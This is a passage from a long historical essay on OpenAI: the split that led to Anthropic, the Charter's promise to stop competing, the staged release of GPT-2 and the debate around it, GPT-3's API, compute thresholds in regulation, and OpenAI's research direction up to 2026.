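Whether OpenAI did more harm than good depends largely on what others would have done without it. If Google would have built something like GPT-3 at about the same time, OpenAI did little to speed up development and gained a chance to study the problems early. But other laboratories copied the GPT-3 method for two years, which suggests that OpenAI did speed them up.

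Amodei co-wrote six of the seven main papers discussed here, all except InstructGPT, and also helped to lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal essay, "Big Blob of Compute", in which he argued that machine intelligence is essentially a matter of scale, according to 龙 in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese report of a September 2026 article in The Atlantic.

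### The departures that led to Anthropic

In December 2020 Amodei and six colleagues announced at an online staff meeting that they were leaving. The colleagues included his sister Daniela and Jack Clark, who ran policy. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors.

OpenAI (2020) announced Amodei's departure on 29 December and mentioned no disagreement. It said he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". Altman wished them well. Amodei thanked him and said they shared the same goal. Mira Murati, who had led the launch of GPT-3 as a commercial service, took charge of research, product and partnerships. She said OpenAI would learn about safety partly by putting its models into products.

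Amodei was blunter in a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, which Business Today (2026) reported. He asked why anyone would argue with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", and also cited concerns about safety and governance. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) describes Anthropic's founders as convinced that scaling would keep working and that safety had to be part of a system's design from the start, so opposition to large models was evidently not why they left.

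The most detailed account is Kevin Roose's Atlantic article, for which he interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat logs, according to 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026). Roose traces the break to 2017, when Musk was withdrawing and OpenAI needed money. Brockman and Sutskever discussed what insiders called the "Countries Plan", under which governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. That December, Amodei emailed them to warn that the plan would intensify an arms race, might lead to human rights abuses and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

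OpenAI disputes that the plan amounted to a sale. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that OpenAI had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Five people described the plan to Roose, and Brockman had suggested a government project in a July 2017 email, so there was certainly a proposal of some kind.

Roose also reported later quarrels with Altman. During the Microsoft negotiations, Amodei wanted to protect a promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safer project and help it instead. He insisted that Microsoft have no veto over another organisation's acquisition of OpenAI, since such an acquisition was the most likely way to keep the promise. Altman told him Microsoft would not agree. During the private test of GPT-3, Amodei asked for the list of approved customers and later said he had found a longer list that Altman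 hadn't mentioned.

Other reports put more weight on personal conflict. A Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima in 2026 cites the founders' concerns about safety, but also old personal wounds and struggles over power and credit. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* describes a 2020 meeting that ended in shouting, at which Altman accused Amodei and his sister of organising criticism of him to the board. Amodei reportedly offered to stay if he could report directly to the board and never work with Brockman again, and OpenAI refused.

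The accounts also differ on how many people left. eWeek reports that Amodei left in 2021 with his sister and a dozen others, whereas Roose and R&D World count seven founders in all. More staff probably followed the first seven over the next few months. The departure was much less friendly than the public farewell suggested. OpenAI cut the seven off from the meeting, their email and their laptops moments after Clark typed that he loved everyone. The two sides had been negotiating for some time, under the name "The Divorce", over how many staff the group could hire, which research papers it could take and whether either side could criticise the other in public.

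The 2026 trial did little to settle the matter. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". Her testimony makes Amodei's complaint more believable, but it was not about the events of 2020.

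Anthropic sells itself as the safer company, so its founders have a reason to attribute the split to principle, while OpenAI has a reason to present it as a clash of ambitions. Still, Amodei put his objections to the Countries Plan in writing three years before Anthropic was founded, so his concern about how OpenAI would handle AGI was probably sincere. That concern is also hard to separate from his distrust of Altman, because the Charter's promise depended on the people who had to keep it, and by 2020 Amodei did not believe they would.

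OpenAI kept using the preference method after Christiano left. Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, led the InstructGPT team with Ryan Lowe. By the time the InstructGPT paper came out in March 2022, Christiano, a co-author, was at the Alignment Research Center, and another co-author, Amanda Askell, was at Anthropic.

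## Openness, the Charter and the release of GPT-2, 2016–2020

When OpenAI was founded, it promised to encourage its researchers to publish. Three weeks later, its leaders were already discussing when they might stop. On 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded them an email from someone whose name does not appear in the published copy. The sender had seen Musk, Altman and others praise open-source AI in interviews and warned that their approach might be very dangerous. The email linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex.

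Sutskever answered within the hour. He said the essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system quickly far surpasses human ability. If that happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He did not say how likely he thought this was, but he accepted the conclusion, writing that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came nearer. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that sharing the science helped with recruitment for the time being. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

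OpenAI's leaders put this more softly in public. When a Wired fact-checker sent Brockman questions in March 2016, he drafted an answer that Musk approved. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later it "might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would always give away the benefits. The leaders were therefore open about the possibility that openness might end, but they did not mention that they valued it partly as a way to hire people. Some of the researchers they hired had turned down higher pay elsewhere, probably in part because they expected to work in the open.

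In 2024 OpenAI cited the exchange as proof that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". It supports that narrow point, though a one-word reply is weak evidence that he had thought it through. The exchange gives little guidance on how open OpenAI should have been with the much weaker systems it built in its first years.

### The Charter of April 2018

OpenAI made reduced openness its official policy in April 2018, when it published its Charter. It would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefited everyone.

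OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research at the time. It expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It did not give competition as a reason for publishing less, although in January of that year Karpathy had warned Musk that OpenAI's papers were helping Google for free.

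OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affected society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. Competing to build stronger systems had been a way to raise money or attract staff, and the Charter made it a condition of the mission. The Charter does not address basic research separately. A team like Kingma's could still justify its work, but most easily by showing that it helped keep OpenAI at the cutting edge.

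The Charter's most unusual commitment was that OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

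In principle, this commitment is compatible with technical leadership, since OpenAI would try to lead and would stop competing only if a trustworthy rival was about to win. But OpenAI would have to judge the rival's values, caution and chances just when it had the most to lose by stopping. The Charter does not provide for an outside judge, and a laboratory that considers itself the most careful may never decide that a rival qualifies.

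### What became of the promise to stop competing

Roose reported that Amodei tried to protect this promise during the Microsoft negotiations. In a 2023 post about its plans for AGI, OpenAI still described the promise as a commitment to help other organisations with safety "instead of racing with them". It presented the promise and the cap on investors' returns as ways to give the company the right incentives. OpenAI has since abolished the cap.

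*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, set out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them includes the promise to drop out and help a competitor. Altman did expect periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but that would be a shared delay rather than a withdrawal by OpenAI.

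Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. She also described its rivalry with Anthropic, which early in 2026 refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models. On 28 February OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War to fill the gap. The deal did not break the Charter's promise to step aside, which applies only when a rival is close to AGI, but the two companies were clearly far from helping each other.

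Her conclusion goes slightly beyond the documents. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause intact, and OpenAI does not seem to have announced that the new principles replace it. That month, however, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as its guide to building AI and to public policy. There is no public sign that OpenAI ever thought a rival had met the clause's conditions. The promise is therefore still published, but it would be unwise to count on it.

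OpenAI also removed the reference to safety from its formal mission statement. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the versions in the non-profit's tax filings and found that the 2024 version was a single sentence about benefiting all of humanity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the removal of "safely" to the company's restructuring.

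### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first applied the Charter's clause on publishing to a major model on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2. It published a paper but released only the smallest of the four models and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger models, the training code and the web pages used for training. OpenAI quoted the Charter's sentence that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and said GPT-2 might be an early case of such concerns.

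OpenAI named four possible kinds of misuse: misleading news articles, impersonation of real people, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing. GPT-2 would make these easier by automating the writing. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that others could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

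In May OpenAI turned this into a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects after each step. The table uses OpenAI's later parameter counts, which are slightly higher than the original paper's.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | Released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% | paper and code for generating text |
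| May | 355 million | 23% | samples from all four models, part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | 50% | technical report, model agreement for sharing with partners |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Synced (2019) reported the final release the day it came out. Before releasing each new version, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from it, how soon others were likely to build something similar, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already available.

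Meanwhile, OpenAI gave outside researchers private access to the larger models, and in its August update it named four partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether GPT-2's text was still detectable after someone trained the model further on a particular subject.

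Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had selected some of the generated articles, as a propagandist would, so the result shows what someone could do with GPT-2 rather than how good its average output was. In a later survey, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model, since people could already get text almost as convincing.

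The Middlebury researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that these could produce propaganda for each ideology. By November, OpenAI had seen discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence that the model was safe, because until then only partners had access to the full GPT-2, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. The lack of evidence could mean that the worry was exaggerated, that the precautions worked, or that misuse went unnoticed.

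Detecting machine-written text turned out to be difficult. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system might need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Suppose a machine wrote 10,000 of a million posts on a website, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post. It would catch 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flag 49,500 that people wrote, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

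By November other organisations had released larger language models. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, to give the field a complete example of a staged release. By then the process was more useful as practice for later releases than for preventing misuse of GPT-2.

### The dispute over GPT-2

Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking attention. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused it of using danger as clickbait. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, and that many stories about an AI too dangerous to release then appeared on the same day. The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement, but the announcement made such stories easy to write.

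Zachary Lipton, in commentary carried by Zeus News, thought the researchers might be sincerely worried but that OpenAI had also arranged the publicity. He objected that dozens of laboratories could soon match GPT-2, so withholding it achieved nothing. A reader rightly responded that OpenAI had said it expected others to reproduce the model and only wanted to buy time. Lipton replied, with some justification, that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to begin a serious discussion.

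Hugh Zhang made a more substantial objection in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as fake photographs. Governments have to restrict access to a bomb because knowing about it does not protect anyone, but a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done little damage because everyone has heard of it. By this argument, the safest course was to let as many people as possible see what GPT-2 could do.

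Zhang also thought that secrecy would harm research. Other scientists could not build on GPT-2 or fully check OpenAI's claims, and less trustworthy laboratories might copy the practice to hide weak results. He suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date, which would give the public a short time to prepare. He then corrected his article because he had judged GPT-2 partly from the wrong page of samples, and the correct samples were better.

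Eric Zelikman answered him in The Gradient with *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried more about the volume of fakes than about any single one. Someone had sent the US telecommunications regulator huge numbers of false comments against net neutrality, and investigators could identify them because the wording was nearly identical. GPT-2 could word every comment differently. Websites might then have to verify every user's identity, and people would lose their anonymity.

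Zhang's argument has a gap, as Zelikman's shows. A reader who knows about GPT-2 may doubt a particular comment, but still can't tell which of a thousand comments are fake, or what the public thinks. However, Zelikman expected a copy of GPT-2 to appear within months, and admitted that governments and large companies could easily build their own. If he was right, withholding the model could only cause a short delay, and would do the least to stop these governments and companies, the actors he was most worried about.

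The student Connor Leahy tried to copy GPT-2, training a model of the same size in about a week on hardware at least as powerful as OpenAI's. He planned to release it but changed his mind after talking to other people, including some at OpenAI. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*, he reported that his copy was much weaker than the original. Its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. Small differences in the training set-up had greatly affected the result, so copying GPT-2 was harder than its critics had suggested.

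Replicating GPT-2 was still not very hard. In August 2019 Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released OpenGPT-2, a model of the same size with similar perplexity on most tests. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling did much of the work, and the project used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The team adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and collected their own web pages from Reddit links. That month OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

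MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) included reactions to the staged release. Cohen thought that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text that such models generated. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use in this case but might set a precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said that the field would need examples of how to handle risky research and that OpenAI was creating one.

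The staged release delayed public access to a full-sized model by about six months and probably prevented little harm. Altman wrote in 2026 that the worry about GPT-2 was "obviously in retrospect" misplaced. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a more careful essay by Clark, who was by then at Anthropic. Clark thought people can be right about a future risk but wrong about when it will arrive. Cheap fake text did become common, but mostly after much better models than GPT-2 came out.

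### GPT-3: access for customers

OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. Instead of releasing the model in stages, as it had with GPT-2, on 11 June it opened an application programming interface (API). The API lets a developer's software send text to the model and get an answer back, while the model stays on OpenAI's computers. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, called the API the laboratory's first commercial product. When OpenAI set up its capped-profit company fifteen months earlier, it had said that it would develop technology rather than commercial products.

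OpenAI's API began as a free, private two-month trial, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API. Sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Most small companies could not run such a large model themselves. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse, whereas it could never take back a model that people had downloaded. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI promised to cut off customers who used the service for harassment, spam, radicalization or fake grassroots campaigns.

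The last reason addresses the main difficulty with GPT-2, where each step of the release was irreversible. It also fits well with the first, because controlling access both prevents misuse and lets a company charge, so nobody can tell from the decision alone which mattered more. OpenAI gave its commercial reasons openly and listed them first.

In a later review of two years of experience with the API, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. This supports Clark's point that risks are hard to predict. It is also an argument for controlled access, because a company that runs the model can see how people use it.

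On 22 September 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services, and Microsoft called the licence exclusive. Other customers could still use GPT-3 through the API, and tens of thousands had applied, but only Microsoft could work with the model itself. The licence gave Microsoft special rights to OpenAI's best model, although OpenAI had been founded to keep AI from belonging to one large company. OpenAI could answer that the model was still "open" in Sutskever's 2016 sense, since many people could benefit from using it.

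Larger models were also harder to copy, which made secrecy more effective. Two students could copy GPT-2 with $50,000 of computing, but GPT-3 took far more compute than almost any university could afford. Leahy, who had held back his copy of GPT-2, co-founded a volunteer group called EleutherAI in 2020 to build an open counterpart to GPT-3. Its largest model, from 2022, had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

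OpenAI became more secretive with GPT-4 in March 2023, when it did not disclose the model's size or training data, citing competition and safety. The Charter had mentioned only safety and security as reasons for publishing less. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Ben Schmidt (2023) noted that the GPT-4 report looked like a scientific paper but named a company as its author. He suspected that OpenAI withheld the details partly to make copyright lawsuits over its training data harder.

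Competition could also be a reason for releasing a model. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, Altman said he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home (Willison, 2026). He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Sutskever had given a different reason for openness in January 2016, when he valued it for recruitment. Asked publicly in February 2025 about releasing models for download, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" (Willison, 2025). OpenAI released two such models that August.

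### Publication norms and control of access

GPT-2's release influenced other developers. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, and the makers of Grover had explicitly adopted a similar approach. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but doubted it justified the fanfare. The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, explaining that this matched the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. The Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits, began a project with OpenAI on responsible publication.

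*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, discussed GPT-2 and recommended that outsiders audit models during a staged release. Auditors chosen by the developer may keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access, so the report proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2, described staged release as one option between full secrecy and full openness. She also cited Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an example of how staged release can fail. The company first let people use the model only on its own computers, but someone leaked it after 12 days.

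GPT-2 led to a lasting policy at OpenAI. Altman wrote in 2026 that the company had discovered "iterative deployment", releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them, through the episode. This is a favourable account of his own company, but earlier evidence supports it. In comments to a US government agency about downloadable models, OpenAI wrote that with GPT-3 it "again faced the question of how to release it" and presented the API as its new answer.

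The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide from July 2025, includes staged access among its examples of safety measures. A developer might begin with approved users and widen access as evidence comes in, or delay making the model available for download. This closely resembles what OpenAI did in 2019 and 2020. But many companies worked this way by 2025, so the resemblance alone does not show that the code's example came from OpenAI.

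### Compute as something governments can measure

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it recommended that governments monitor the spread of AI and measure how quickly its capabilities were improving. OpenAI's "AI and compute" analysis had shown the previous year that outsiders could roughly estimate the compute behind well-known systems from published details, but the GPT-2 announcement did not propose measuring compute.

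Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins, from the planned size of the model and its training data, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. Large training runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide.

Several governments have since written compute into their rules:

| Rule | Threshold, in operations | What it triggers | Compared with GPT-3 |
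|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, July 2025 | 10²³ | model probably counts as general-purpose AI | a third as much |
| EU AI Act, duties from August 2025 | 10²⁵ | presumption of "systemic risk", with safety duties | 32 times as much |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | transparency rules for "frontier" developers | 317 times as much |

An American executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

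OpenAI's role in the compute thresholds is much less certain than its role in staged release. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues gave policymakers better figures when they set out to extend and correct OpenAI's 2018 analysis, and Willison (2024) described Clark as an early supporter of government regulation of large training runs. Neither link shows that the thresholds exist because of OpenAI. Compute is an obvious measure once training runs cost millions of dollars, and lawmakers had many other advisers by 2023.

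Clark had become more cautious by 2024. He still supported government monitoring, but warned that governments seldom give back powers, so nobody should base far-reaching rules on a confident prediction of one particular danger.

A fixed threshold also becomes less meaningful as methods improve, because later models can do the same things with less compute. The cost of repeating old work falls even faster, because chips improve too. In *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, Willison (2024) described how Karpathy's software could retrain the smallest GPT-2 on a single eight-processor machine. The AI Act accounts for these improvements by letting the European Commission change the threshold without a new law.

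## Basic research at OpenAI since ChatGPT, and how the early years are now judged, 2022–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 without expecting much from it. Brockman told Stratechery in September 2026 that GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022, and that OpenAI wanted practice at running a public chatbot before it released the stronger model. ChatGPT used the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to try it, so there was little sign that anyone else would want it. Less than four years later, ChatGPT had about a billion users.

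Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, quotes Calvin French-Owen, who saw OpenAI's staff grow from 1,000 to 3,000 in little more than a year. French-Owen compared the company's beginnings to Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He said a group of scientists and tinkerers had produced a hugely popular consumer app by accident.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 that the company was very research-focused when she joined in 2021. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, according to Piedmont Exedra, and a contrast between past and present suited their argument that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Still, her description fits French-Owen's, and it helps to date the changes. By 2021 OpenAI had already closed its robotics team and was using most of its computing power on large models. It had given up much of the variety of its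 early research while it was still mainly a research laboratory, before it turned towards products.

### Research inside a product company

OpenAI's research leaders say they still make room for open-ended work. Jakub Pachocki, who joined in 2017, is now chief scientist, and Mark Chen, who worked on Image GPT, is chief research officer. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, Pachocki, Chen and colleagues (2025) discussed how to protect fundamental research inside a product company. The need to protect it suggests that it competes with products for people and hardware.

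Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) describes a laboratory of 500 people with 300 internal projects, which Chen ranks. If each person works on one project, that is fewer than two people per project, much like the groups of one to three that Schulman remembers from the early years. But the number of people per project probably varies widely. The reasoning team alone grew from a dozen people to more than 300, according to Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025). If both figures count the same kind of staff, fewer than 200 people worked on everything else.

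Researchers also have less say over what they work on than they did in the early years. Chen now helps decide which ideas get computing power, and few ideas can go far without it. Metacast's *OpenAI's Research Chief On The Soup Wars, Poker And The Next Models* (2025) credits him with favouring bold, exploratory projects over incremental updates. Chen spoke while Meta was trying to hire his researchers, so he had a reason to make OpenAI sound like a good place for ambitious work.

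In French-Owen's more ordinary description, most ideas start as small experiments, and the promising ones become part of a bigger training run. Researchers adjust the data as well as the algorithms. Small experiments are therefore still common, but their main purpose is to improve the next large model. An idea like Glow, the algorithms team's reversible image model, would have no obvious place in this process because it needed a different kind of network.

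### The reasoning models

The best evidence for the leaders' account is the work on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and learn to do this well through reinforcement learning. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. He and a colleague spent the night of those results at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than themselves in their lifetimes. OpenAI released the first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024.

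This was exploratory research by the standards of the early laboratory. A small team was looking for a general method, less than a year after ChatGPT had given OpenAI strong reason to concentrate on its product. Some of the people involved had been at OpenAI in its early years. Pachocki had worked on Dota, and Ashvin Nair, who later worked on o1, had been an intern in 2017. Reinforcement learning, which the leaders had bet on in those years, worked much better on a language model that had already learned a great deal from text. The games programme probably helped OpenAI with this work by training people, although Google also had plenty of experts in reinforcement learning.

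Jerry Tworek, who ran OpenAI's reasoning team and left in January 2026 after nearly seven years, doubts that the company still allows work of this kind. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* quotes his farewell message, in which he said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he said in a later interview that he wanted to do risky fundamental research, which was no longer possible at a company that put measures such as user growth first. The Decoder also reported that he thought all the major AI companies were building nearly identical technology and pushing their researchers towards short-term wins.

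Tworek had seen OpenAI turn a small project into one of its main lines of work, so he knew what its support for new ideas looked like, though people who leave a company tend to stress what it lacked. The success of reasoning may have been part of the problem. Once 300 people have a method that works, most of them will spend their time improving it, and the person in charge has little time to look for the next one.

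Schulman had left on better terms in August 2024. He said he wanted to return to hands-on technical work and focus on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". He went to Anthropic, but within months he left for Mira Murati's new company. His praise was about safety research and came more than a year before Tworek's comments, so it does not contradict them.

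### The narrowing of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI faced the opposite criticism, that it had cared too much about research. Heath (2026) wrote *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* for TIME after two weeks at the company's headquarters and more than twenty interviews. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, describes a company that wanted its models to solve problems in the laboratory but neglected what programmers needed at work, such as picking up an interrupted task or combining many files. Anthropic had won over many of those programmers. Its annualised revenue was above $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI.

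Altman thought OpenAI had made mistakes in research as well as in products. "Specifically on pretraining in research, we fell behind where we wanted to be," he told TIME, as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). OpenAI had become known for its pretraining work with GPT-2 and GPT-3. The rapid growth of the reasoning team may have drawn people and hardware away from pretraining.

Tworek's complaint and TIME's can both be true, because a company can put enormous effort into raising its models' scores on hard problems while neglecting both risky new methods and the details customers care about.

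OpenAI responded by doing fewer things. It wound down the video app Sora, a partnership with Disney and a separate web browser, and moved people and computing power to its programming agent, Codex. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was so short of computing power that "you've got to really prune" and keep the areas that help each other. Asked in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* why OpenAI had bet on GPT when Sora was making real progress, he argued that a laboratory can't easily sustain two different kinds of model when computing power is limited.

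Brockman said OpenAI trained its new model, Astra, on more than 100,000 graphics processors. That is at least 65 times as many as OpenAI Five used at its peak, and each is much faster. In 2016, with far less hardware, OpenAI had planned to keep testing ideas that did not fit its view of the field. Ten years later, Brockman did not think it had enough computing power for a second branch. OpenAI had more computing power than before, but a single competitive model also required more, and some was needed to serve a billion users.

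OpenAI also hopes that machines will do more of the exploring. Pachocki and Chen described an automated researcher that can come up with new ideas as one of the company's big bets. Pachocki discussed it again in April 2026 in Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. According to the blogger Chiang's notes on that interview, OpenAI aims to have a system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. It seems to have roughly met the first target. In August, according to 爱范儿, it showed TIME a system that could do work that would take a junior AI researcher a week.

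By October its models were producing basic research in other fields. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three discoveries, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Another result showed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers, is false. OpenAI called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to form groups to interpret them.

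The algorithms team had published new ways to build AI systems. OpenAI now shares much less of this kind of research. Brockman would not discuss Astra's size or architecture, so outsiders can't tell how many new ideas went into it.

### Could a few people have built ChatGPT in 2018?

Researchers from the early years disagree about what was missing. In December 2025, Schulman said that "with full hindsight" a few people could have built a model as good as GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. TeamDay gives two slightly different versions of the quotation, so the exact wording is uncertain. In both, Schulman mentions nanoGPT, a small program for training language models that was written by one person and runs on one machine. TeamDay concludes that the barrier was knowledge and conviction rather than computing power or team size.

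A rough calculation makes the claim look plausible, at least for a laboratory like OpenAI. OpenAI Five, the Dota program, used about 6.7 × 10²² operations, mostly in 2018 and early 2019. At 6 operations per parameter per token and the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a language model with N parameters needs

6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations

Setting this equal to OpenAI Five's total gives N ≈ 23.6 billion parameters and about 472 billion tokens. GPT-3 had seven times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training on human preferences would have helped too, as it later did with InstructGPT. The result might have come close to GPT-3.5, but the comparison is uncertain because OpenAI has never published that model's size.

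OpenAI therefore had much of the necessary computing power in 2018 but used it on a video game. A few people could have written the program, but training the model would have taken a large cluster, not one machine. NanoGPT is good evidence that the code can be short, but the models it trains on a single machine are about the size of GPT-2, so it provides little evidence about the hardware that GPT-3.5 required.

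The hindsight also came from expensive experiments. OpenAI learned what large language models could do by training GPT-2 and GPT-3, because small models would have misled it. DeepMind then needed hundreds more training runs to find the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. Schulman is probably right that a small team with a large cluster could have done it if someone had told them what to build. In 2018 nobody could have told them, partly because nobody had yet paid for the large experiments.

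### Sutskever's return to ideas

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that the field had gone through an "age of research" from 2012 to 2020 and an "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years. In the first period, he said, people tried different things and hoped for something interesting. The scaling laws and GPT-3 then gave companies a recipe in which more data and compute would reliably produce a better model. Companies loved it because it was a low-risk investment, whereas nobody can say in advance what researchers will find. Soon everyone was doing the same thing, and there were "more companies than ideas".

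He thought the recipe was reaching its limits, because the supply of text is finite and models generalise much worse than people do. He expected a hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform everything. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Nair saw a similar limit in reinforcement learning, which he said does not generalise beyond the kind of problems a model has trained on.

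Sutskever had already shifted his emphasis once, from ideas to hardware, between his 2016 and 2017 emails to Musk. In 2025 he explained that the bottleneck changes over time. He said researchers in the 1990s had good ideas, but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly. In his view, computers are now large enough to test most ideas, so good ideas have become the bottleneck. He pointed out that AlexNet needed only two graphics processors and the transformer at most 64.

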